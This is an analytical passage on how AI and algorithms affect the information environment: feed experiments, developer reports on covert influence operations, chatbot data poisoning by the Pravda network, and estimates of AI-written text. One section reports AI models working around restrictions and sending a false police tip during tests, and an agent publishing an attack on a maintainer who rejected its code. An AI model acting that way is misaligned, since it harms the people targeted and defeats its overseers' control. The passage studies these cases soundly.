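Recommender systems affected what people saw long before chatbots did, and researchers have tested them on a much larger scale. For the 2020 US election, Meta and outside academics ran a set of experiments that lasted about three months. In one, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) showed a random share of consenting users the newest posts first instead of the usual ranking (*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*). More than 23,000 people on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram took part.

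The change led people to spend much less time on the platforms. They saw more political content and more material from untrustworthy sources, and on Facebook they saw less uncivil language. But the researchers detected no effect on how people felt about the other party, how extreme their views on issues were or how much they knew about politics.

Two related experiments on Facebook gave similar results. Removing reshared posts cut the political news people saw and left them knowing less about the news, but did not detectably change polarisation. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (2023), Nyhan, Settle and colleagues cut the content that 23,377 users saw from politically like-minded sources by about a third. None of the eight attitudes the researchers had chosen in advance to measure changed detectably.

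In a 2024 letter to *Science*, Bagchi and colleagues pointed out that Meta had made emergency changes to its ranking around the election, which reduced the share of untrustworthy news in the ordinary feed. The experiment therefore did not compare a chronological feed with Meta's usual algorithm.

Later experiments on X did find effects on attitudes. For *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) gave 1,256 volunteers a browser extension that reordered their feeds during the 2024 presidential campaign, which they could do without the company's cooperation. A language model picked out posts that expressed hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic measures, and the extension moved these posts up for some people and down for others. After ten days, people who saw less hostility felt warmer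 towards the other party and people who saw more felt colder, with shifts of just over 2 points on a 100-point scale.

In 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues assigned nearly 5,000 American X users to either the algorithmic feed or the chronological one for seven weeks (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). People who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one became more conservative in their policy priorities and in their views of the war in Ukraine and the criminal investigations into Donald Trump. Switching the other way had no comparable effect. Neither switch significantly affected which party people identified with or how they felt about the other party.

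The asymmetry probably arose because the algorithm showed people more posts by conservative activists, and some people then followed those activists. When they later turned the algorithm off, they still saw posts from those accounts in the chronological feed. This may also explain the 2020 results. Meta's users had been using its algorithmic feeds for years, and the experiment tested only the effect of switching the algorithms off. If an algorithm's influence persists after it is switched off, that test can fail to detect it.

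The treatments also differed. A chronological feed changes many things at once, and some of the effects may cancel out, as when Facebook's users saw less incivility but more untrustworthy material. The browser extension changed one thing, which the researchers chose because they expected it to affect hostility. X in 2023 also had a different owner and mix of posts from Facebook in 2020. Even the two experiments on X agree only in part, since one changed how people felt about the opposing party and the other changed their opinions on issues. The results are consistent with each other, but they do not support the general claim that algorithms polarise people.

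### When everyone changes at once

Nearly all these experiments share a limitation. Researchers change what some individuals see or use while almost everyone else carries on as before. They can then measure how the change affects one person in an unchanged society, but not what happens when everybody has changed, which is the concern of the systemic framing.

The two can differ because people affect one another, a problem that statisticians call interference. Suppose that a new ranking rule makes each user 2 points more hostile to the other party. Suppose also that users pick up hostility from their friends, so that each point by which the friends' average rises adds half a point to the user's own. If researchers apply the rule to 1,000 people scattered across a huge platform, hardly any of their friends will have it, and the experiment will find an effect of 2 points. If the platform applies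 it to everyone, each person's shift *s* has to satisfy

*s* = 2 + 0.5*s*

which gives 4 points. The experiment was accurate about individuals and missed half the effect on the population.

Interference can also make an effect look too large or hide a loss, as in the earlier model of public comments, where a tactic helped one person but hurt everyone once all used it. In *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?* (2013), Crépon and colleagues found a similar problem with job counselling in France. Young people who received counselling found work sooner, but partly at the expense of others looking for the same jobs.

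Some effects of a feed algorithm appear only when the feed changes for most users, not just for one user and their contacts. Politicians and newspapers write to suit the ranking that most of their audience has. When Meta gave a small share of its users a chronological feed, newspapers had no reason to write differently, so those users saw the same material in a new order. If Meta had changed the feed for everyone, the material might have changed too. The null results of 2020 therefore do not settle how algorithms have affected politics as a whole.

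Researchers can capture more of this by assigning whole communities instead of individuals. They might give one set of schools a chatbot that answers directly and another set a chatbot that guides pupils, then compare the two. Pupils who copy from one another or argue in class would mostly have the same version. The estimates would be less precise, because people in the same school resemble each other. If each school has *m* pupils and the correlation between pupils in the same school is *r*, the effective sample size is the number of pupils divided by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*. With 100 schools of 500 pupils and a correlation of 0.05, the 50,000 pupils give only about as much precision as 1,900 independent ones.

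The French study used a more informative version of this design, varying the share of eligible job seekers offered counselling from none to all across 235 local areas. Its researchers could then compare people without counselling in areas where few others had it with similar people in areas where many did. Any difference between those groups has to come from other people's counselling. A similar experiment could give an AI writing assistant to a quarter of the students in some universities and three quarters in others, then test whether the writing of students without one changed too.

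A staggered rollout uses time in the same way, by introducing a product in some places before others. Facebook spread gradually through American colleges from 2004, and Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022), in *Social Media and Mental Health*, found that students' mental health got worse at colleges that had just received it, relative to colleges still waiting. Because most students at a college got access together, the estimate includes some of the effects of students' use on one another. But Facebook had not chosen the order at random, so the researchers had to assume that mental health at early and late colleges would otherwise have changed in parallel. A company could get cleaner evidence by randomizing the order.

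Researchers can no longer do this for chatbots themselves, since people almost everywhere can already use them. But a developer could still stagger a change to a chatbot, for instance by releasing a version that flatters users less city by city. Researchers can also build very small societies of their own. Ashkinaze and colleagues did so by passing ideas only between participants in the same condition, which let the effects of AI build up over successive rounds.

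None of these designs isolates a community completely. People in two cities with different chatbots would still read the same national newspapers, elect the same national government and write on the same web, from which developers take the text to train the next models for both. Bengio and colleagues call it highly speculative that individual losses of judgement could add up to a wider social breakdown, and note that researchers lack methods for measuring such combined effects.

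## Records of campaigns and incidents

Records of real campaigns supplement experiments, which show what AI can do to consenting participants. The records show what propagandists have tried on people who had not consented, and how they reached an audience. AI developers now publish some of the most detailed records, because they can read what a propagandist asked a chatbot to write and then look for the result online.

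### How developers find and grade campaigns

OpenAI's investigators start with accounts on the company's own service and trace activity from there. In a case they named Operation Fish Food, they compared ChatGPT's output with public posts and found exact matches on X and Telegram, according to Dagens' *ChatGPT accounts linked to Russian network used to fuel covert influence campaign*. OpenAI tied the operation to Rybar, a pro-Kremlin brand on Telegram, but many of the accounts that posted the text had not disclosed any link to Rybar.

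Operators also leave evidence of their campaigns when they use chatbots for office work. A Chinese operation that OpenAI called Sneer Review used ChatGPT to write a performance review describing how the team had set up and run the campaign. The accounts' online behaviour closely matched the description, according to KIOS's *OpenAI takes down covert operations tied to China and other countries* (2025).

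A developer therefore sees the preparations unusually well but sees less of what follows. OpenAI couldn't confirm how all of Fish Food's text reached the public, and some of the accounts also posted material that OpenAI's models had not written. Operators also mix tools. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) mentions a Chinese operator who used more than one AI model, so any single developer may see only part of a campaign.

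An influence operation is a coordinated attempt to sway opinion while hiding who is behind it. OpenAI compares these operations using the Breakout Scale, which sorts them into six categories by how far they have spread beyond their own accounts. Nimmo (2020) proposed it in *The Breakout Scale* for investigators who watch a campaign as it runs and have no practical way to measure whether it changes anyone's opinion.

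In May 2016 the Internet Research Agency, a Russian company that ran fake American accounts, organised two opposing rallies in Houston from about 5,500 miles away. Fewer than a dozen people came to one and about 60 to the other, and nobody was hurt. An observer cannot say whether the Russians succeeded without knowing what they wanted. News outlets reported that up to 126 million Facebook users could have seen the agency's posts, but that total does not help much either, because it covers only potential viewers on one platform.

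Nimmo's scale is based on whether a message spreads from where an operation planted it to people unconnected to the operation, something investigators can observe. The examples below are Nimmo's.

| Category | How far the operation has spread | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One platform, within the community where it started | 15,000 tweets accusing Polish protesters of being fake, which died out within a couple of hours |
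| 2 | Several communities on one platform, or several platforms without reaching new communities | A pro-Chinese network of hundreds of accounts on three platforms, whose only visible reactions came from its own members |
| 3 | Several communities on several platforms | The "Pizzagate" conspiracy theory before the press reported it |
| 4 | Mainstream media | A *Los Angeles Times* article that embedded tweets from two of the Internet Research Agency's fake Americans |
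| 5 | Celebrities, politicians or other prominent figures | WikiLeaks' offer to publish material that Russian military intelligence had stolen from the Democratic Party |
| 6 | A policy response, another concrete action or a call for violence | The resignation of the party's chair after the release of the stolen emails |

A higher category means a larger or more influential potential audience, but not necessarily a larger effect. Nimmo notes that a politician may repeat an operation's claim in a debate and see it rejected. A single category can also cover very different amounts of exposure. One article on a regional news site and a week of national television coverage both count as media coverage, and a call for violence puts an operation in Category 6 however few people read it.

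The scale suits operations that need a large audience, but *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that it has proved limited for others. In one case described in Help Net Security's *Fraudsters integrate ChatGPT into global scam campaigns* (2026), a few accounts, probably in China, used ChatGPT to write consulting invitations to American state officials and policy professionals, and tried to move the recipients onto video calls. OpenAI found no evidence that anyone engaged. If one well-placed official had, the operation might have achieved its purpose while remaining in the scale's lowest category.

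The grades also come from a company with an interest in low ones. OpenAI uses the scale to grade abuse of its own product, and the scale's inventor, Nimmo, had become a principal investigator there by June 2025. Outsiders can check a grade against public posts and news articles, but they cannot see the prompts or any accounts that the investigators missed.

### Small audiences, with exceptions

OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024) covered five campaigns and concluded that the company's services had not significantly increased the campaigns' audiences. None scored above Category 2, a low rating, according to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops*. Stoic, a marketing firm in Tel Aviv, ran one of the campaigns. Meta removed 510 Facebook accounts associated with the firm, but only about 500 accounts followed its pages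 and fewer than 100 had joined its group.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) describes a Chinese actor who used ChatGPT to write short comments and long articles in Spanish that denigrated the United States. Mainstream outlets in Latin America published the articles, some under the name of a Chinese company. This was the first time OpenAI had seen a Chinese actor place such articles in the region's mainstream press.

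The Fish Food case, which OpenAI published in February 2026, comes closest to a controlled comparison. ChatGPT produced seven tweets from a single prompt, and six X accounts posted them. The least viewed tweet got 57 views and the most viewed got more than 150,000. The smallest account had 827 followers and the one with the largest reach had more than 600,000. The tweets probably differed little in quality because they came from one prompt, so the obvious explanation for the gap in views is the popularity of the accounts.

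But AI wrote all seven tweets, so the comparison cannot show whether human writers would have done better or worse. It supports Simon, Altay and Mercier's narrower point about distribution, that using AI to write text does not by itself give the text an audience.

Two other Russian campaigns in the same report tried to reach the audiences of existing news sites. Operation Trolling Stone produced Spanish articles and comments about the arrest in Argentina of a man accused of leading a Russian cult. Most of its Facebook pages had a few hundred followers and little interaction, but regional Argentine news sites carried some of the articles, which put the operation near the bottom of Category 4. Operation No Bell published commentary on world politics under the name of an invented academic. It reached few people on social media, but African news websites ran several of its articles, as Help Net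 Security reported.

In June 2026 OpenAI reported on two operations that probably came from China. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) found no evidence of meaningful breakout. One operation amplified Americans' complaints about the electricity that data centres use. The other criticised American tariffs, and OpenAI put it in Category 1 because it stayed on one platform and did not spread. The *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) also describes operators who posed as Chinese immigrants in the United States, including students, mothers and clerks. ChatGPT refused when they asked it for personal attacks on Li Ying, a Chinese dissident.

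Opposition to data centres shows how hard it is to assess an operation that joins an existing argument. Many of the complaints about electricity came from real people, and an investigator who found fake accounts among them would learn little about why the others were angry. Exposing the accounts could also give a company or an official an excuse to dismiss genuine complaints as foreign propaganda.

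In August OpenAI banned accounts that promoted a fake Israeli think tank, the International Burke Institute. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) traced the operation to Russia. The operators used ChatGPT to write posts advertising the institute and to remove wording that might mark them as Russian speakers. They did not use OpenAI's models for the institute's articles. OpenAI sampled 36 of these articles, and 34 were copies of real academics' work, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts posing as a fake Israeli think tank*. The institute credited research on migration policy to a professor of food science. An article on Germany's "traffic-light" government used the Russian word for a traffic light. OpenAI put the operation at the lower end of Category 3.

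### A front with real employees

Six weeks later, OpenAI reported a much more capable front. Its *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (8 October 2026) describes a Russian operation, "Dark Clark", and an Iranian one, "Bogus Bylines". Dark Clark was the first Category 5 operation OpenAI had disrupted, according to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*.

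Dark Clark ran the Social Research Center, whose public work covered the Indian diaspora in Latin America and India's relations with the region (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*). People in Russia secretly controlled the center through an invented person called Mia Clark. They hired researchers in Latin America, paid their salaries and directed their work. OpenAI concluded that the staff did not know whom they were working for. According to 24 Chasa's *OpenAI*, the company inferred that the Russians were in charge because they had used ChatGPT to write reports discussing salaries, hiring and dismissals.

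According to Lautman, in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin's Network*, the center published more than 60 articles, many of them original research. The deception concerned who employed the center's staff and why. The staff were real people who had interviewed real experts, so their work, unlike the Burke Institute's plagiarism, could hold up when a sceptical reader checked it.

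The operation's widest reach came from Peru. According to the operators' own reports, they posed as a regional education authority and persuaded schools to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera. Ukrainian nationalists admire Bandera, who led a drive for independence before and during the Second World War, but many Poles revile him because his movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. The Peruvian outlet *Extra* reported that one school had held such an event. KJZZ's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) says that after a Polish news report about the event, a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested banning people who professed support for Bandera from entering Poland.

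The story reached Poland because teachers followed what looked like an official instruction, editors ran the story and a politician reacted to it. AI played a modest part, as the operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports for their superiors, and AI-generated fakes were a minority of their work.

Some of the other fakes quickly caused trouble. During protests in Bolivia in May, the group circulated a recording in which an employee of the state water company supposedly said that the government was about to declare a state of emergency and cut off water to La Paz. The Bolivian government had to deny this, according to 24 Chasa. In Ecuador, the group spread a fake recording of the Ukrainian consul insulting Ecuadorians.

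A grade of 6 is arguable, since a school held an event and a government responded. But the operators had written to the schools directly, so the events were part of planting the story, and the government's denial may not amount to a policy. The top grades leave room for judgement, and there are few cases to compare.

It also doesn't show what difference the campaign made, and nobody knows how many Poles or Peruvians changed their minds. SKEMA Publika's *Maps Without Destinations* (2026) argues that researchers can assess influence rigorously only by comparing what people did with what they would probably have done without the campaign. Bandera was already a source of tension between Poles and Ukrainians, and a far-right politician might have demanded the same ban after some other story.

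### Editors as the route to readers

The operators of Bogus Bylines submitted articles to editors under the names of seven invented journalists, most or all of them supposedly Western. They used ChatGPT to prepare the articles, which covered the conflict between the United States and Iran. According to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT is already being weaponized to publish war propaganda in US newsrooms*, they asked it to check each draft against a publication's submission requirements, accepted its edits and then asked it to write an email to the editor. OpenAI found almost 100 articles across about a dozen outlets, the earliest from July 2025 and the latest from October 2026. The total includes syndicated articles, so it may count some texts more than once.

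One article reached the *Port St. Joe Star*, a Florida newspaper, through PeaceVoice, which had supplied the paper with opinion pieces for years. The publisher trusted PeaceVoice, so did not check who the writer was. NBC News found that the Middle East Monitor, based in London, published at least 21 articles by four of the invented journalists. The operators also posted on Daily Kos, an American site with a community section where anyone can publish without prior review.

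OpenAI put the articles in Category 4 and the operation's social media comments in Category 2, according to Qazinform's *OpenAI disrupts Russian, Iranian AI-enabled influence operations*. Category 4 is generous for some of the articles. Hindustan Times' *Iranian operatives used AI to plant fake stories in US media* reported that none of the outlets CNN identified appeared to be a major mainstream news organisation, though some had large audiences online. The comments did much worse, typically drawing likes, views and replies in single or double digits, many of them from the operation's own accounts.

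Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, thinks AI mattered more to the Iranians than to the Russians. The Russians used it as a shortcut, he told NPR in a story carried by KJZZ, and "it helped get them caught". For the Iranians, it produced English convincing enough for real outlets, which he thinks a similar operation would have found much harder a few years earlier. This effect is plausible, and it qualifies the view that polish adds little to propaganda. Editors deciding whether to accept an article from a stranger probably care whether it sounds native, even if people reading a post may not.

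Both groups inflated their results. The Russians asked ChatGPT to find events in the target countries that they could claim credit for, even if they had not been involved. The Iranians' internal reports used what OpenAI called a "deceptive calculation" of the group's reach on social media. OpenAI could not establish who the Iranians were or whether Iran's government had directed them, but it thinks they were probably a commercial firm working for a client, which would have an obvious reason to exaggerate. The documents from which investigators learn most about an operation's methods are therefore poor evidence of its success.

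The highest published grade rose from 2 in May 2024 to 5 in October 2026, but better AI explains at most part of the rise. Dark Clark received its 5 largely for tricking schools, and the trick would have worked with a human-written email. OpenAI noted that both groups' methods largely resembled those of operations before generative AI. Its decision to publish the 5 is also some evidence that it does not simply grade abuse of its own product leniently.

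### Election advertising in the open

In late 2024 the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined 78 election deepfakes that *Wired* had collected from around the world and found no intent to deceive in 39 of them. For example, a candidate in California who had lost his voice used a clone of it to speak at meetings, and journalists in Venezuela used synthetic presenters to protect themselves from the government. Kapoor and Narayanan argued that people could have made most of the deceptive examples cheaply without AI. That was a fair description of 2024, but video generators have since improved so much that it is weak evidence about the present.

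By 2026 AI had become an ordinary tool of American campaigns. The Wesleyan Media Project, a research group that tracks political advertising, counted 220 AI-generated ads that year, backed by more than $137 million in spending. The average was about $620,000 an ad, thousands of times the cost of the fake Biden recording in New Hampshire. The spending gives some indication of how widely the sponsors wanted the ads to be seen, but it doesn't show whether the ads changed any votes.

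Only 27% of the ads carried a disclaimer. Whether the other 160 or so should have had one depends partly on state disclosure laws, which vary.

These ads are hard to classify as misuse because most of their sponsors acted openly and within the law. Investigators have no hidden sponsor to identify, and a developer that banned a sponsor's account would be taking a side in a lawful campaign. It can also be hard to decide whether an ad is deceptive. In October 2025 the Republican Party's Senate campaign committee released a video in which a synthetic Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, spoke about the government shutdown. Schumer had said the words to a reporter, but not on camera, and the video carried a small label marking it as AI-generated. A viewer could learn what Schumer had said and still falsely remember seeing him say it.

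Each such ad may be defensible by itself, but together they could cause systemic harm by increasing the liar's dividend, making it easier for liars to dismiss real evidence as fake. Counting the ads cannot show whether this happens.

### The Pravda network and chatbots

Some propaganda may be written mainly for chatbots to absorb. The Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites, republishes pro-Kremlin material in dozens of languages. It publishes millions of articles a year but attracts few human readers, so several researchers concluded that its purpose was to get its claims into chatbots' training data and search results. They called this "LLM grooming", after the large language models that chatbots run on.

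NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, tested the idea in March 2025. It took 15 false claims that the network had spread and put each to ten major chatbots as a neutral question, as a leading question and as a request from someone who wanted to spread the claim. Of the 450 replies, about 33% repeated the false claim, 48% debunked it and 18% gave no answer. Some chatbots cited the network's articles as sources.

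NewsGuard's 33% figure comes from questions only about claims that the network had pushed, and two thirds of those questions assumed the claim was true or asked for help spreading it. The audit is evidence that the chatbots could repeat Russian propaganda, but the figure does not measure how often ordinary users encounter it.

In *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025), Maxim Alyukov, Mykola Makhortykh and colleagues argued instead that a chatbot searching the web repeats claims from an unreliable site when it finds nothing better, whether or not anyone planned it. In their test of four chatbots, only 5% of replies repeated disinformation and 8% referred to sites in the network, usually with a warning that the source was disputed. Most of these references came in answers to narrow questions on which reliable outlets had published little.

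Both explanations could be true, since a propagandist can look for subjects that reliable outlets ignore and deliberately fill the gap, and may not need millions of articles to do it. But they imply different remedies. Blocking the network should solve much of the problem if chatbots are misled by the volume of articles. If the cause is a lack of good sources, another unreliable site may take the network's place, and it would help more to publish accurate answers to obscure questions or to have chatbots tell users when they have found no good source.

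Researchers could distinguish the effect of publishing volume from that of a gap in reliable coverage by asking chatbots the same questions over time. If a chatbot started repeating a claim after the network had published it thousands of times, even though reliable sources already covered the subject, volume would be the likely cause. If it stopped as soon as one good article appeared, the likely cause would be the gap in coverage. Researchers would also need to test the chatbots with web search switched off, since a model that learned a claim in training might repeat it long after the website had disappeared.

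### When the AI system is the source

AI systems sometimes put false or damaging material into the information environment without being asked to. In July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model, sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website that collects information about unsolved murders. Anthropic disclosed this that October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, along with other actions its models had taken on real websites during tests and internal work. In most of these cases, the model worked around a restriction when it should have stopped.

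The tip did little harm because it was marked as spam. But the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable", according to *Fortune* and *The Business Times*. Anthropic judged the overall impact of the incidents minimal and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. According to Qazinform, OpenAI has also confirmed that its agents interacted unexpectedly with the websites of two federal agencies, the Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission.

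In February 2026, an AI agent calling itself MJ Rathbun published a blog post attacking Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain Matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing graphs. The agent had submitted a change to the code, which Shambaugh rejected because the project required a human to take responsibility for contributions. The agent then looked into his past work and wrote the post, which accused him of prejudice against AI and of protecting his own position. Shambaugh described the episode in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*.

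The agent's anonymous operator later said that they had not told it to write the attack, but they had given it a written personality that included an instruction not to back down when it believed it was right. The operator's conduct looks more like recklessness or negligence than malice. Saying that the agent acted "on its own" could mislead, because although no human chose Shambaugh as a target, a human had made the agent combative and left it running with little supervision.

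Within days of the agent's attack on Shambaugh, the technology news site *Ars Technica* covered the dispute in an article that contained quotations Shambaugh had never said. A journalist with no hostile intent had carelessly used an ordinary AI tool, which made up the quotations. The site withdrew the article.

These incidents show that AI systems can cause such harm unprompted, which was only hypothetical in the AI city planner example. They can't be used to estimate how often this happens, because there are no public figures for how many agents were at work or how many of their actions nobody reviewed.

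### What the records leave out

A campaign appears in a developer's report only if the operators used that developer's model, the investigators noticed them and the company chose to publish. Operators who run an open-weight model on their own computers don't meet the first condition. Several of the operators who were caught had described their work to ChatGPT in detail, so more careful ones may go unnoticed.

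Published records can overrepresent clumsy operations because they are easier to catch. In a hypothetical case, if investigators catch half of 80 clumsy operations but only a tenth of 20 skilled ones, they will report 40 clumsy operations and 2 skilled ones. Skilled operations would make up a fifth of the total but less than a twentieth of the published cases, so a reader would conclude that nearly all operations are clumsy.

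The record is also biased in the other direction. As Nimmo points out, a story that spreads across several platforms tends to attract journalists, who may expose the operation behind it. Failed operations that nobody noticed are also missing, so the published cases look more successful than the average attempt. Nobody knows which bias is larger. Counting cases over time does not show which, because a rise may mean more propaganda or only more investigators.

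Whether an incident is recorded also depends on whether someone can tell who or what was behind it. OpenAI held the accounts used for Bogus Bylines, so it could describe the campaign without knowing who had paid for it. An outsider who found the same articles would have seen only what appeared to be seven freelance writers with strong opinions. The Philadelphia tip became public because Anthropic reviewed its models' past actions. The attack on Shambaugh became public because its target recognised that an AI agent was behind it and wrote about it. If the agent had posed as a human programmer, the same post would have looked like an ordinary quarrel.

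These records are least complete for harm that has no culprit. If millions of people received slightly slanted answers from a chatbot, or an agency's staff missed the one comment that mattered, there would be no account to ban or incident to report.

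## Measurements of the environment as a whole

The combined effect of ordinary uses of AI might show up in totals, such as the share of web pages that AI helped to write or the number of people who visit a newspaper's site, even though none of these uses would be grounds for banning an account. Researchers can follow these totals for years without knowing who wrote a particular page or why.

### Counting texts without judging authors

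Software that detects AI writing makes mistakes in both directions. Suppose a detector catches 90% of AI-written pages and wrongly flags 2% of human ones. If AI wrote 10% of a large sample, the detector flags 10.8% of it, made up of 9 points of AI text and 1.8 points of false alarms. A researcher who knows both error rates can recover the true share:

(0.108 − 0.02) / (0.90 − 0.02) = 0.10

The same detector is a poor basis for accusing anyone of using AI. People wrote one in six of the pages it flagged, and if AI had written only 1% of the sample, people would have written more than two thirds of the flagged pages. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) mentions that the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review in October 2026, after a journalist reported that a detector had flagged nearly all of it. The story's author denies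 using AI.

A large sample reduces random error, but it can't correct for a wrong estimate of the detector's error rate. If the detector in the example really flags 4% of human-written pages, the true share is 7.9%. Visokay and colleagues therefore estimated false alarms from pages archived before 2022, hardly any of which were written by AI, and let the error rates differ by language, type of site and length of text. They estimate from 5.1 million pages in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, that about 24% of pages in August 2026 contained text written or edited by AI (95% interval: 22.9% to 24.4%). The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

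The interval understates the uncertainty. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Pew Research Center, found significant signs of AI authorship in 10% of English-language pages in July 2026. Visokay and colleagues put the share for English-language pages at 32.8% a month later, using the same archive and one of the same detectors. Much of the gap probably comes from differences in definitions and corrections. The Pew team reported the pages its detector flagged, while Visokay and colleagues adjusted for AI text that their detectors missed.

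Including old pages also lowers the total. Bestvater and colleagues found signs of AI in more than a third of pages published since ChatGPT's release. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) sampled new English-language websites from the Internet Archive and classed about 35% as AI-generated or AI-assisted by mid-2025.

Most of the growth is on sites few people visit. Visokay and colleagues sorted sites by how many well-connected sites link to them. AI text appeared on 27.5% of pages in the least connected group, which includes dog-walking services and hair salons, and on 11.6% in the most connected, which includes Harvard and the *Financial Times*. On .gov and .edu sites the share was about 6%. The total counts every page equally, regardless of how many people read it, so the share of AI text in what people read on the web is probably below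 24%. The size of the difference is uncertain because links only roughly indicate readership and, as the Pew Research Center notes, the archive probably underrepresents sites that require payment or a login.

### Papers, reviews and public comments

Researchers can also estimate the share of AI text in a collection without classifying individual texts. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) explains one method, which measures how often each word occurs in human writing and in AI text produced for the same purpose, then finds the mixture of the two that best fits the collection. The estimate depends on which model produced the AI text and on the instructions it was given. Two teams that used such methods on computer-science abstracts from early 2024 estimated shares of 18% and 35%.

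Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, avoided that problem by looking only at changes in real papers. Before ChatGPT, the word "these" was on course to appear in 33% of biomedical abstracts by December 2025, but it appeared in 50%. AI must have added it to about 17 of every 67 abstracts that would otherwise have lacked it, so at least about 25% of abstracts had AI help. Using many such words together raised the estimate to 68% of abstracts and 89% of full papers (standard error 3 points).

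Holzwarth and colleagues estimate that 52% of papers in 2024 were LLM-assisted, far above earlier estimates. *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* (2025) put the figure for that year at around 10%. Holzwarth and colleagues argue that older methods based on gaps in word frequency gave only a lower bound. Their method assumes that human vocabulary would have kept to its earlier trend. This assumption becomes less safe every year, because people who read a lot of AI text may pick up its words and others may deliberately avoid them.

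The 89% includes papers in which AI polished only one paragraph, so it does not mean that AI wrote nine tenths of biomedical research. For 2025 as a whole, the estimate was 37% for authors in mainly English-speaking countries and 72% for authors elsewhere, which suggests that many scientists use AI to write in a foreign language. This benefits them and perhaps their readers.

Estimates of how many peer reviews are AI-generated depend as much on what counts as AI-generated as on the detector. *Sem-Detect* (2026) compared two detectors on reviews of about 600 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a large machine-learning conference. One classed 24% of the reviews as fully AI-generated and the other 5%. They disagreed mainly about reviews that mix human and AI work. The detectors found at least some AI involvement in 56% and 66% of the reviews, respectively.

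AI involvement does not necessarily make peer reviews worse, so a count of AI-written reviews does not measure damage. The AAAI-26 conference openly supplied AI reviews for less than $1 a paper. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports that in a survey with 5,834 responses, people preferred these to human reviews on several criteria, including technical accuracy. However, the survey was optional, and people's preference for a review does not prove that it was right.

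Figures for social media are older. *Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) cites an estimate that AI wrote about 2.5% of Reddit posts between January 2022 and July 2024, and roughly 40% of articles on Medium and Quora. The Reddit average includes eleven months before ChatGPT was released, so it is weak evidence about the site today.

The share of AI-generated text varies similarly in politics. *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts* (2026) reports that by 2026, more than 15% of motions in the British parliament and 9% in the Swedish one contained at least one AI-generated paragraph. In two FCC proceedings, by contrast, a detector classed only 2 of 144 public comments as fully AI-generated, according to the Technology Policy Institute's *AI Isn’t Flooding FCC Comments (At Least Not Yet)*. Those comments came mainly from companies and organised groups, not mass campaigns.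 The American tax authority reports more trouble with AI-written comments. They make duplicates harder to find, and the agency has no policy for them, according to a review quoted in Accounting Today's *IRS blitzed with AI generated comments on proposed tax rules*.

The congestion model described earlier predicts that poor comments could crowd out useful ones. *DOCKET* (2026), which links 42.3 million comments to American federal rules, finds little sign that poor comments generally overwhelm the process. Commenters bring specialised knowledge about a third of the time, and when agencies rewrite a provision, they adopt commenters' wording in 11% to 26% of cases. These averages could still hide a few offices that are overwhelmed.

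*DOCKET* also found that language models, when asked how a rule should change, mostly repeated claims that governments and industry had made and rarely those of unions, advocates or individuals. Telling a model to adopt a persona did not reduce this imbalance. If citizens let such models decide what to say, an agency could receive a narrower range of views even as the number of comments grows.

An online petition site provided a better test of consequences, because it introduced an AI writing tool in Britain, Canada and the United States but not in some other English-speaking countries. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) analysed more than 360,000 petitions. The share of AI-written petitions rose sharply where the tool was available. In a smaller sample, the petitions became better written and more persuasive, but not more successful. After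 the tool was introduced, writing quality became a weaker predictor of whether a petition would gain at least ten signatures. This fits the idea that polished writing loses its value as a sign of effort once everyone can produce it.

### Where the "1%" comes from

Bengio and colleagues report that only around 1% of the content flagged as misleading on social media is classified as AI-generated, and they cite this as a reason to doubt that AI manipulation is widespread. Their source is a Meta blog post by Nick Clegg, then the company's president of global affairs.

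Clegg (2024) claimed in *What We Saw on Our Platforms During 2024's Global Elections* that ratings on AI content about elections, politics and social topics made up less than 1% of all fact-checked misinformation on Meta's services during that year's major elections. Meta's outside fact-checking partners made these ratings, according to Axios' *Elections dodge deepfake threat* (2024).

The numerator of this fraction includes only AI content on certain subjects, while the denominator includes misinformation on every subject. Suppose fact-checkers rated 10,000 items as misinformation, 1,000 of them on politics or social topics, and AI had produced 90 of those 1,000. Clegg's figure would be 0.9%, although AI accounted for 9% of the political and social items. AI-made health scams would not raise the figure. Clegg gave no underlying counts, so nobody outside the company can calculate the share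 that Bengio and colleagues describe.

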